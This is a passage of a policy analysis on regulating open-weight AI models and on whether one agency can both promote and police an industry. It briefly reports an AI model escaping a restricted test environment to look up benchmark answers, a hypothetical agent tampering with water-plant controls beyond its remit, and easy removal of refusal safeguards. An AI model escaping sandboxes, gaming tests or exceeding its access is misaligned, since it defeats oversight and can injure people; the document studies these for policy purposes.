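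3. Identify the defenses that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it insufficient to establish how much open models added to the risk. For example, a study might show that a model gave out dangerous information without checking whether a web search would have done the same.

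There is now much better evidence on cyberattacks, such as those through the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers work in public, so outsiders can sometimes see a security fix before users receive the update. A criminal who works out the flaw from the fix can break into people's computers in the meantime.

Skilled people could do this before language models existed, so some risk would exist even without open models. That risk was limited because few people had the skill and the work took time. Criminals can also try a closed model, but its developer may notice and close the account. Automatic updates already shorten the period of exposure, and security software may catch an intruder later.

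Evidence for the fourth step comes from a study dated October 29, 2026, and listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In the study, GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases before users had the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. An open model can therefore make this kind of attack cheap and do much of the specialist's work without a company monitoring its use.

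In this case, the browser's developers can defend users well by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. They can also use the same model to find out which fixes reveal the most to attackers. Devices that rarely receive updates, such as some hospital equipment, are harder to protect against similar attacks. The main uncertainty is how many criminals would use the method, which a laboratory study cannot measure. On this evidence, the marginal risk is real and falls mainly on people whose software updates slowly.

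A weakness of the test is that the baseline shifts with each release. If ten releases in a row each add 5 percent to a risk, the last developer can truthfully call its contribution small, even though the total risk has risen by 63 percent. An agency using the test would need to track the total risk as well as what each release adds.

### Tests of longer attacks

Breaking into a company's computer systems usually takes many steps, and AISI uses simulated networks to test whether models can complete them. One, called "The Last Ones," has about 20 machines and a 32-step path to the attacker's goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets ten attempts and starts with access to the network.

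In AISI's July report, GLM-5.2 got about as far on this network as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. On 70 shorter tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. These ranged from work for a data analyst with little security knowledge to problems that require ten years' experience. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks and because a model may stall for reasons unrelated to hacking skill.

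Kimi K3 did better a few weeks later. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had done so six and seven times.

The two institutes also gave Kimi K3 details of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asked it to build attacks. It scored 32 percent, including credit for partial progress, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code it chose on the target. The best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

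*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. When researching software flaws, Kimi K3 did relevant work but did not carry it through to a confirmed security impact.

These tests could overstate or understate the danger of open models. The simulated networks in the July tests had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company should be harder to attack. But UK AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. UK AISI and CAISI also tested the US models with safeguards turned off, while the public versions have them on. A criminal might therefore get more help from an open model that is five months behind than from a more capable closed model that refuses.

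### Safeguards inside the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any lasting safeguard has to be in the model itself. People can often undo refusal training easily, and AISI found that refusals barely slowed its tests of open models anyway. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best closed models on capability but far behind them on safety.

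Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents about dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted learning the missing knowledge through 300 million tokens of further training on related text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

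Moonshot applied a version of this approach to a model about 400 times larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more of the later training that developers use to improve a finished base model, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training because it did not want to extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot then ran its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

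| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removed material is the main reported difference between the two versions of K3.1 Pro, so comparing them helps show what the removal did. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but reversed fewer than 10 of the 57 points that extra training had added to K3.1 Pro's score. Much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, so a model that gets better at repairing code will probably get better at breaking it. Moonshot also made the cuts after the base model's first training, so the model may have kept what it had already learned about attacks. Filtering may work better for biology, where a developer can remove specific facts with less damage to skills that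 users want.

The cut looks more effective when judged by marginal risk. K3.1 Pro would have scored above DeepSeek's open model without the cut, but it scored below. The release therefore added little to what people could already download, at least on this one test, which Moonshot wrote and ran itself.

AISI's December test is less reassuring, because it used the released model, which already had the cuts. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

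A careful test would also cover what a model could do after other people modify it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model was still weaker than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time. It was slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but did not advance much on them overall. OpenAI relied partly on these findings when it decided to release gpt-oss. An agency could ask for the same kind of test, although a US state might struggle to require one from a Chinese developer such as Moonshot.

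### Time for defenders and permanent access for attackers

The best argument for tolerating open release is that open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders a warning. When a closed model shows a new hacking skill, companies can use that model to find and repair their own weaknesses before an open model has it. Suppose a hospital group needs six months to replace software that a new closed model can break into. It would finish a month early if the lag were seven months, but would be exposed for two months if the lag were four.

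The warning is most useful to organizations that can use the best closed models, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI selected for early access in spring 2026. The change it warns of can also be very large. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Claude Mythos Preview, released that spring, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. In July, AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. By December, it had found an open model at the level of Mythos 5, a closed model released two months after the Preview.

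The best argument for restriction is that a dangerous ability stays public after the warning period ends. Suppose hackers using a model cause $200 million of damage a year. If the model is closed and its developer withdraws it after three months, the damage totals $50 million. If the weights are public and annual damage halves each year as defenders adapt, the total approaches $400 million, eight times as much.

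Both arguments can be right about the same model. The lag gives defenders time to repair individual flaws, which reduces the damage from a particular attack. But defenders can't remove the model's general skill at finding new flaws, which will remain useful against any neglected system. The balance therefore depends heavily on how quickly the likely victims repair their software, which none of these tests measured.

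### Threats other than hacking

The evidence is firm for every threat that a release is permanent and that people can remove at least some of the model's safeguards. The lag of several months is also well supported, but only for general ability and hacking, where several groups found it with different tests. AISI cautions against using its results to draw conclusions about other dangerous abilities.

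A lag of a few months would help much less against a biological weapon. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to develop and authorize, longer than any lag in the table. However, an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill, which a downloaded model can't supply. OpenAI's 2025 test found only a small addition in biology, but much stronger open models have since overtaken the model tested. The size of the marginal risk is therefore much less certain in biology than in hacking, and a mistake would be harder to repair.

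Loss of control is a different problem because the danger can come from a user who means no harm. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI's agents had done something similar in July, but OpenAI could stop them by shutting down its own systems. When thousands of organizations run their own copies of an open model, each has to notice an escape and stop it.

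## Where do open weights strain the tools of oversight?

Publishing a model's weights disables some tools of oversight and leaves others intact, depending mostly on when they are used. While a company still holds the only copy of the weights, a state can require it to write documents, run tests and disclose information. Most later remedies depend on control that the company gives up when it publishes.

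| Tool | With public weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Still works | It governs the company's conduct |
| Testing before release | Works only before release | A bad result afterwards cannot bring the weights back |
| Incident reporting | Works in part | The developer seldom sees how people use the model |
| Monitoring of users | Fails, except where a company hosts the model for others | Requests never reach the developer |
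| Audits after release | Still work | Anyone can test the weights, though nobody can repair every copy |
| Corrective orders | Work for new downloads | People who have the old version can keep it |
| Shutdown | Fails for copies on private machines | Nobody within the state's reach controls them all |

### Frameworks and testing

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, and some matter more than others for an open model. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the developer must describe how it protects "unreleased model weights" from theft, a requirement that stops mattering for a model once the company publishes its weights. The developer must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and precautions when deciding whether to deploy a model. This review matters more for an open model because the company can't reverse its decision after publishing the weights,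 whereas a company that hosts its model can tighten the precautions later.

Publishing weights also limits the available precautions, because request filters and bans on abusive accounts run on the developer's servers and do not apply to copies hosted elsewhere. A large developer that promised such precautions for a model and then published its weights would probably have broken its own framework, and California's Attorney General could sue. But SB 53 does not require a framework to cover how dangerous a model would be after someone removed its safeguards, so an open developer can comply without addressing the most important question about its model.

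Answering that question requires testing, which is harder for open models than for hosted ones. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a model's abilities no longer depend only on the computing power used to train it. Many models do better with more time to reason before answering. Connecting a model to other software, called scaffolding, can also extend what it does. The company that hosts a model controls how long it reasons and can restrict how customers use it, but anyone who downloads the weights can change both. A developer that spends $10 of computing on each test task learns little about what an attacker could do with $1,000, roughly the cost of each Firefox attack built with the open model GLM-5.3.

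A test in March can't include scaffolding that someone writes in October. The developer of a hosted model can test again in October and restrict the model if the results are bad. The developer of an open model can run the same test, but if the results are bad, it can only publish a warning and a safer version.

### Incident reports

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) about critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" within 15 days of discovering them, but it does not require developers to search for incidents. A company that hosts a model may find incidents in its own logs, while a company that has published the weights depends on news stories, researchers and complaints. The law does help by requiring every frontier developer's transparency report to give the public a way to contact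 the company, so an email from a victim could start the 15-day period.

Developers also have to report fewer kinds of incidents when a model's weights are open. They must report an incident that has not yet harmed anyone only if the model deceives "the frontier developer" to get around that developer's controls or monitoring. A copy running on someone else's computer is not subject to those controls. If it deceives a bank that runs it, for example, the definition does not apply, and the state gets no early warning.

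The definition also covers an unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury. Whether a modification is unauthorized probably depends on the license. If the license forbids training the model for weapons work and someone does it anyway, the developer may have to report any resulting death. If the license allows any modification, this part of the definition does not apply. A developer can therefore reduce what it has to report by choosing a more permissive license. The legislature probably had theft and tampering in mind.

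People other than the developer can fill part of the gap. OES must accept reports from the public but does not have to review them. For an open model, a report from a hospital's security team could be the best information the state receives. The legislature could require OES to review such reports without adding duties for developers, though the office would need more than the two positions in its proposed budget.

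### User monitoring and audits

Companies that run open models for customers, such as Fireworks, can see the same kind of traffic that a closed developer sees. They could log requests and close accounts, but neither California's nor New York's frontier law requires them to. Both laws impose duties only on model developers, as CSIS notes, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered companies that provide computing power.

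Requiring hosting companies to monitor their customers would cover many users of the largest models, which need expensive servers. It would miss people who run models on their own hardware, including the most careful attackers. The state could not solve this by requiring monitoring software in every open release, because anyone able to modify the software could delete it.

Auditing is the one area where open weights can make oversight easier. A hosted model can change without notice, and an outside tester usually has only the access the developer allows. With open weights, a tester can keep the exact files, run any experiment and let another laboratory repeat it.

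Auditors can still examine the company. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years, so investigators in 2029 could compare what a company knew in 2027 with what it told the public.

Auditing every modified version of a popular model would be impractical, and a good result for the original shows little about a retrained version. An auditor who finds a serious flaw can warn people, but a detailed warning may help attackers, and some copies will never be fixed.

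### Corrective orders and shutdown

An order to correct or withdraw an open model faces a legal obstacle as well as a technical one. Slater explains that widely used open-source licenses give lasting permission, so the original developer generally cannot revoke it for people who already have the software. If a court made a developer remove a model from its website, others could keep sharing copies under the license until the state obtained orders against them too.

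Ordering download sites and cloud companies to cut off access would involve more businesses that had done nothing wrong, and determined users would lose access last.

California's November recommendations would require companies to have verified plans to "shut down their models if needed," according to the governor's announcement. Newsweek reports that the plan describes several layers of intervention rather than a simple off switch. For an open model, one layer could be an order to hosting companies, which would have some effect even though private copies would keep running.

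Neither the governor's list of recommendations nor Newsweek's account mentions weights that people have already downloaded. The phrase "their models" could mean every copy of a model that a company trained, or only the copies it runs. SB 1047 had the same ambiguity until amendments limited its shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. If the new duty covered every copy, no company could lawfully publish the weights of a model subject to it, because nobody could verify a plan to shut down copies on strangers' computers. If it covered only the copies the company runs, it would offer little protection against a dangerous open model.

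### A release under current law

Suppose a company that had $600 million in revenue last year trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In March 2027 it publishes the weights under a license that allows any modification. A firm with 12 employees downloads them and fine-tunes the model to run water treatment plants, using 10^22 operations, or one twenty-thousandth of the original training compute. The model keeps stopping to ask for confirmation, so the firm trains away much of its caution. In September the firm's agent gets into the controls of a plant it was never meant to run and changes the chemical dosing, and thirty people fall ill.

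Before the release, the company had to publish a safety framework and a transparency report. As a large frontier developer, it had to summarize in the report its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It did not need anyone's approval to publish the weights.

The accident looks like a loss of control that caused bodily injury, which is a critical safety incident under SB 53. The 12-person firm knows most about it but probably has no duty to report it. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model using, or intending to use, more than 10^26 operations, and the firm used far fewer. The original company may have to report the accident once it discovers what happened. But it could argue that the firm's version is not one of "its" frontier models, or that it could not have lost control of the model in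 September because it had already given it away in March.

The case for reporting would be stronger if the agent had seriously injured 60 people. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm that a developer's "deployment" of a model materially contributes to, and publishing weights counts as deployment. The dispute would then be over how much the release contributed and whether the company could have foreseen the accident.

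If the plant were in New York, the reporting deadline would change more than who is responsible. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it could cover a downloaded copy running there. Frontier developers would still have the duty to report. If the accident counted as an incident involving one of its models, the original developer would have to report it within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred.

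The penalties in SB 53 do not depend on the injuries. The original company could owe up to $1 million for each violation if it had failed to publish a required document or report a reportable incident, misled the public about the risk, or broken its own framework. A company that assessed the risk honestly, published the summary and followed its framework would owe nothing for releasing the weights. The 12-person firm would also owe nothing under SB 53.

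SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so the injured people could sue under ordinary negligence law. They would have a stronger case against the firm, which removed the model's caution and connected it to a water plant. But a firm of 12 people may not have the money to compensate them. The Attorney General could also sue under general business or nuisance law, as in the lawsuit against OpenAI.

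A court could order the firm to switch off its agent, and that would work because the firm runs it. A court might also order the original company to stop distributing the weights, but SB 53 gives the state no power of its own to require this, and a judge might doubt the need for it when the fault lay in the firm's changes. Even after such an order, other people who had already downloaded the original weights could keep using them.

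### The same release by a smaller developer

If the original company had $400 million in revenue, the model would be just as dangerous, but most of the duties would no longer apply. The company would not need a safety framework. Its transparency report would still have to include facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it could leave out the risk assessments.

The company would still have to report incidents, since SB 53 applies that duty to any frontier developer, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis. SB 53 would also forbid the company to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to large developers. To punish a false statement, the Attorney General would probably have to treat it as an unlawful or fraudulent business practice under the general law, which carries a penalty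 of $2,500 per violation.

Revenue is a particularly poor measure of an open developer's importance, because a company that gives its model away can have many users and few sales. California also counts affiliates' revenue, but an independent laboratory has no affiliate revenue.

The rule also uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If the smaller company's revenue rose to $700 million during 2027, it would become a large developer in January 2028, ten months after publishing the weights. It would then need a framework, but SB 53 would not require a risk summary until the company deployed a new or substantially modified model.

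SB 53's compute threshold creates a different gap when two companies train a model in turn. Suppose one company trains an open model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25 operations of further training. Both amounts count, so the finished model's total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, above the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. But neither company used more than 10^26 operations itself, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer, and nobody has to report an accident.

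A court could close the gap by attributing the original training to whoever last modified the model. In the main example, however, that would make the 12-person firm a frontier developer, along with any student who fine-tuned the model. The Department of Technology can recommend clearer wording in its yearly review of the definitions.

### Exempting open models

The European Union's AI Act gives open models a limited exemption. Companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the models. A company can skip both if it releases a model under a free and open-source license and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The missing documentation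 matters less than it would for a closed model because anyone can examine an open model directly.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk," the Act's category for models that could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the $600 million company's model took 20 times that number. The company would have to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, just as a closed developer would. A company with $400 million in revenue would have the same duties.

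The 12-person firm would probably fall outside the rules in Europe too. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. In this example, a third would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, or 6,700 times what the firm used.

The European design removes duties where a mistake is likely to do the least harm. A blanket exemption would be much riskier, because a developer could escape the law by publishing its weights, and the releases that are hardest to correct would have the fewest rules. Even the limited European exemption leaves a problem of control after release, because the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it can't count on everyone who has downloaded the weights to delete their copies.

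### Matching duties to knowledge and control

California adopted a broader exemption in a law on children's use of technology. The Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), enacted in 2025, requires companies that provide operating systems to ask for a user's age or birth date during account setup and to make an age range available to apps. Slater explains that this requirement makes sense for iOS or Windows, where one company maintains the product and the accounts. It fits poorly with Linux, a free operating system with many versions. Volunteers or small teams maintain some of these, and there may be no central accounts.

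The age law also appeared to make people responsible for the age signal even if they had only contributed code to an operating system or app. Open-source groups warned that this burden could force small projects to stop serving users in states with such laws.

Legislators responded with AB 1856, which limits the law to complete consumer apps and operating systems. It also exempts anyone who distributes such software under a license that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach.

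This change is one basis for Slater's principle that legal duties should follow knowledge and control. He does not think open projects should be entirely free from regulation. He also cites the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which largely exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity but places lighter duties on some organizations that support open-source projects.

The exemption in AB 1856 would work badly in a frontier safety law because it depends on the license rather than on what the distributor knows. At worst, exempting software from AB 1856 means that some children's computers send no age signal. A similar exemption in SB 53 would let the $600 million company escape all its duties by choosing a permissive license, even though it controlled every copy of its model until release.

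The principle works better if lawmakers apply it to each duty separately. Before release, the company knows more about the model than anyone else and can still keep it private, so it can reasonably bear the full set of duties. After release, it can report what it learns, warn users and publish repairs, but it can't watch what strangers do with the model. The 12-person firm knows how it changed the model and where it installed the agent, and can switch the agent off. Hosting companies know something about their own customers.

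On this view, the principle would add duties as well as remove them, because California and New York currently impose none on the firm or the hosting companies. Lawmakers would have to keep the new duties in proportion. For example, a firm that connects an AI agent to a water supply could be required to test the agent and report accidents, while a student who fine-tunes a model to write poetry would have no reason to file anything.

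A weakness of the principle is that a developer can choose not to know about incidents, for example by ignoring complaints. The law would therefore need to require a minimum effort to find them, such as reading messages from the public and following published research on the model. It would also have to treat the release itself as a decision fully under the developer's control. Otherwise, a developer could reduce its responsibility by giving up as much control over the model as possible.

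### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier AI laws to large developers as companies, whatever the size of each model. The laws might cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development. They note that American law often works this way in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. New York has placed its office in a department that supervises banks and insurers and so has experience with this approach.

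Ball and Ramakrishnan base their case largely on the faults of compute thresholds. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at coding. They think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Officials also have to decide which computing to count. A company may use one model to generate training data for another, or repeat part of a training run that failed, and two states with the same threshold could treat that computing differently. Companies would also have an incentive to keep their models just below the threshold.

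A spending test would suit open developers better than California's revenue test. A company that spent $1 billion a year on AI research and had $50 million in revenue would not count as a large developer in California, but a spending test would cover it. Volunteers and small firms would still be exempt. The state could also examine how the company decides to release its models.

But regulating the company does less once it has released the weights. If the original developer goes bankrupt a year after publishing a model, the state has no company to supervise, while the model remains in use. A firm that fine-tunes the model and spends little on research would also fall outside the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose company-based rules as the only AI regulation, and they accept that some harmful uses may need their own laws. Their approach is a good way to decide which developers should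 have duties before a release, but regulating what happens afterwards requires other rules.

### Putting the main duties before release

Since developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, lawmakers could focus on the period before publication. They could require outside testers to remove the model's safeguards and then measure what it can do. They could also require a trial period in which the model runs only on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary.

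Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and users have a 20 percent chance of finding it in each month of a hosted trial. They would have a 49 percent chance of finding it in a three-month trial and a 74 percent chance in a six-month trial. The second three months would add 25 points, about half as much as the first three. They would also delay the release of the weights to those with good reasons to run the model themselves, such as a clinic that can't send patient records to another company. The best American open-weight model trailed closed models by about six months in December 2026, so a six-month trial could double the lag.

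A trial would also miss some problems that matter in an open release. Users of a hosted model can't retrain its weights freely, so they may never discover what a modified version would do. Outside testers could test modified versions during the trial, but they would have to guess what techniques people might invent later. Even a strict system would let through some models that turned out to be dangerous.

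### Is every rule for open models a ban?

Some critics argue that any safety rule for open models amounts to a ban. A developer can't promise how strangers will use its model, so if a penalty depends on what they do, its lawyers will advise against publishing. Volunteers are even more exposed, because they have no lawyers to interpret the rule and no revenue to pay for compliance. The disputes over SB 1047's shutdown clause and the age law show that lawmakers can write duties that open projects cannot meet without intending to ban them.

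That objection is strong against a duty to shut down every copy, monitor every user, or pay for whatever anyone does with a model, but much weaker against duties a developer can meet while still publishing the model. A company can test a model, disclose the results, keep records and report the accidents it hears about without controlling any downloaded copies.

Experience under SB 53 provides some support for this reply. Since the law took effect in January 2026, companies have continued to publish capable open-weight models, including Amazon's Ergo. This evidence is limited, because SB 53 may not cover all of these models, and nobody can count the releases that companies abandoned without announcing them.

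The hardest case is a rule requiring a developer to show that a model would still be acceptably safe after others modified it. People can often remove a model's refusals cheaply, so a model with dangerous abilities might fail this test however carefully its developer trained it. The rule would then forbid that release, as intended, but would not forbid open models in general.

The number of models a pre-release review stopped would depend on its standard. If developers had to rule out all serious harm, few capable models would pass. A standard based on marginal risk would allow a model that added little to what people could already download. But that standard would become easier to meet each time someone released a stronger model, so developers would have a reason to wait for a rival to publish first.

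## Can one body promote open innovation and police safety?

One body can both promote open innovation and police safety, and many American agencies already have similar pairs of duties. On average, these agencies perform somewhat worse than agencies with one kind of duty. But splitting them up has often changed less than critics expected, partly because much of the pressure to favor an industry comes from politicians and voters.

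A dual mandate legally requires one agency both to promote an activity and to regulate its risks. A state AI office with a dual mandate might give start-ups free computing power and also decide whether a company may publish the weights of a dangerous model.

### Why legislators combine the duties

Promoting open innovation and policing safety require the same scarce specialists. An engineer who can strip the safeguards from an open model and measure its capabilities can also teach a university laboratory to test its own work. A state with several small AI offices could soon run out of such people.

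Developers may also speak more freely to an office that has helped them. A volunteer project that finds a flaw in its model has little reason to report it to an agency that only imposes penalties. Officials who work with small developers are more likely to notice when a rule is impossible to follow, as SB 1047's first shutdown clause may have been for anyone who published a model's weights.

The US Federal Reserve's defenders made a similar case after the 2008 financial crisis. The Fed sets interest rates and supervises banks, and some members of Congress wanted to end its supervisory role. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) recounts a March 2010 hearing at which supporters argued that supervising banks gave the Fed information it needed to set monetary policy. Critics feared it would set policy to protect struggling banks and hide its own mistakes as a supervisor. Congress left supervision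 with the Fed but added a vice chairman to lead that work. It also moved consumer protection into a new bureau, which is formally part of the Fed but has its own head.

### How one duty crowds out the other

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) uses the economics of delegation to explain why agencies neglect some of their duties. Agencies tend to avoid tasks that make their other work harder. They also put more effort into work that legislators can measure, because legislators reward it with larger budgets and easier hearings. An agency is therefore most likely to neglect a duty that is hard to measure and interferes with another duty.

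Safety could easily become that duty in an AI office. The office could report exactly how many projects it had funded and how many hours of computing time it had given away, but not how many disasters it had prevented. A safety review that delayed three funded projects would therefore make the office's reported results look worse, even if it prevented a disaster.

Biber expects this distortion even when officials are honest and share the legislature's goals, so bans on gifts and outside jobs would not prevent it. Capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, is a separate problem. A dual mandate probably makes capture easier too, because helping the industry is already part of the regulator's job.

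An agency with both duties could neglect innovation instead of safety. The Food and Drug Administration, one of Biber's examples, must keep unsafe drugs off the market and approve good ones quickly. Deaths from approved drugs make the news far more often than deaths among people waiting for approval. After a serious incident with an open model, an AI office might block releases too readily, since few people would notice the research this prevented.

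### Nuclear power and aviation

The Atomic Energy Commission is the classic American case. From 1954 it had to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants while licensing them and regulating their safety. By the early 1970s some of its own researchers doubted that emergency cooling systems would work in an accident, and critics accused the Commission of playing down such doubts to protect the industry. Congress abolished it in 1974, moving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to what became the Department of Energy.

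Many of the new regulators came from the old Commission and brought its habits with them. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found evidence that the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulators' work. Decades later, supporters of nuclear power complained instead that the regulator was too slow to approve new reactors. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

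The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also began with a duty to promote the industry it regulated. In May 1996 a fire brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida, killing all 110 people aboard. Critics said the FAA had been too lenient with the fast-growing airline, and later that year Congress cut back the promotional duty and made safety the highest priority. But Biber cites a provision, still in the law after 1996, that directs the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics."

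Changing the FAA's priorities did not give it more engineers, and it continued to let manufacturers' employees do much of its checking, including on Boeing's 737 MAX. One of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, after flight-control software that the FAA had not fully understood pushed their noses down. A state that depends on AI developers for technical judgment could have the same problem even if its safety office had no duty to promote innovation.

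### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated the safety of their drilling, and collected the money they owed the government, about $13 billion a year by 2010. That April an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig leased by BP, killed 11 workers and led to a spill of an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later the Interior Department ordered MMS split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

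The conflict of interest looked obvious because slower drilling would have meant less revenue. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* notes that the scandals, in which some employees accepted gifts from oil companies and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts, centered on a program of about 50 people in the revenue division. That division was in Colorado, far from the offshore staff in the Gulf region. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports his argument that its work was also separate from that of the safety staff.

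The separation was deliberate. Before 1982 the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, collected the royalties, and a federal commission concluded that poor collection was costing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The Survey had neglected a duty that did not fit its main mission, much as Biber's theory predicts. The Interior Department created MMS partly to fix this and gave revenue collection its own staff.

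Leasing is more plausibly to blame. The leasing staff worked closely with the safety staff, and Carrigan found a greater danger in this relationship that promotion would weaken regulation, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's review of his 2017 book. He attributes any neglect of safety to political and public pressure for more drilling, and says the close links between the two staffs made that pressure more effective.

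Congressional hearings show how that pressure grew. From 1982 to 1995, MMS employees testified at 22 hearings that discussed regulation substantially. In the 14 years before the spill, they testified at one such hearing, which was mostly about drilling on land. Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama both moved to open more of the seabed. In a Gallup poll in March 2010, the public favored energy production over environmental protection by seven percentage points.

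Carrigan found that officials worked together after the breakup much as they had before. New safety rules may have mattered more. One required companies to write plans for finding and reducing hazards on their rigs. MMS and the industry had been developing this approach together since the early 1990s, and their cooperation helped produce a useful rule, but the rule became mandatory only after a disaster.

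In 2026 the government partly reversed the breakup. The Department of the Interior (2026) announced in April that it would reunite leasing and safety to improve coordination, while keeping existing protections. Its *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order signed on July 10, created the combined agency but left revenue collection separate. The department says the two bureaus had duplicate leaders and computer systems, and that reviews of the spill mainly blamed the companies.

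Critics draw a different lesson from the disaster. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, by the environmental group NRDC, cites an independent commission's finding that putting leasing and safety in one agency created dangerous conflicts of interest. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators have also warned that the merger could harm safety oversight. The merger order gives the new agency's director a year to report on improvements to safety inspections. It also says the merger should advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, so political pressure for production is part of the agency's founding document.

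### A comparison of 144 agencies

Famous disasters are a poor guide to how often dual mandates fail, because people seldom study agencies that combined two duties without trouble. Carrigan's 2012 dissertation therefore compared 144 federal agencies, using the White House budget office's ratings from 2002 to 2008 of how well programs met their goals.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
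| Regulatory work only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulatory work | 95 | 56.2 |
| Both kinds of work | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies that did both kinds of work scored about 9 points below the rest. The gap stayed about the same after Carrigan allowed for the agencies' funding and political leanings.

The mixed agencies' regulatory programs scored 49.0 on average, and their other programs scored 48.2. If promotion usually crowded out regulation, the regulatory programs should have scored much lower than the others. Both kinds of work seem to have suffered, which fits general confusion about priorities better than one duty crowding out the other. But these are averages, so some agencies may have neglected regulation while others neglected the rest of their work.

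The Bush administration's budget office gave more conservative agencies higher scores, so Carrigan adjusted for politics. His comparison still can't prove that combining duties caused the low scores, since governments may combine duties in fields where success is difficult anyway.

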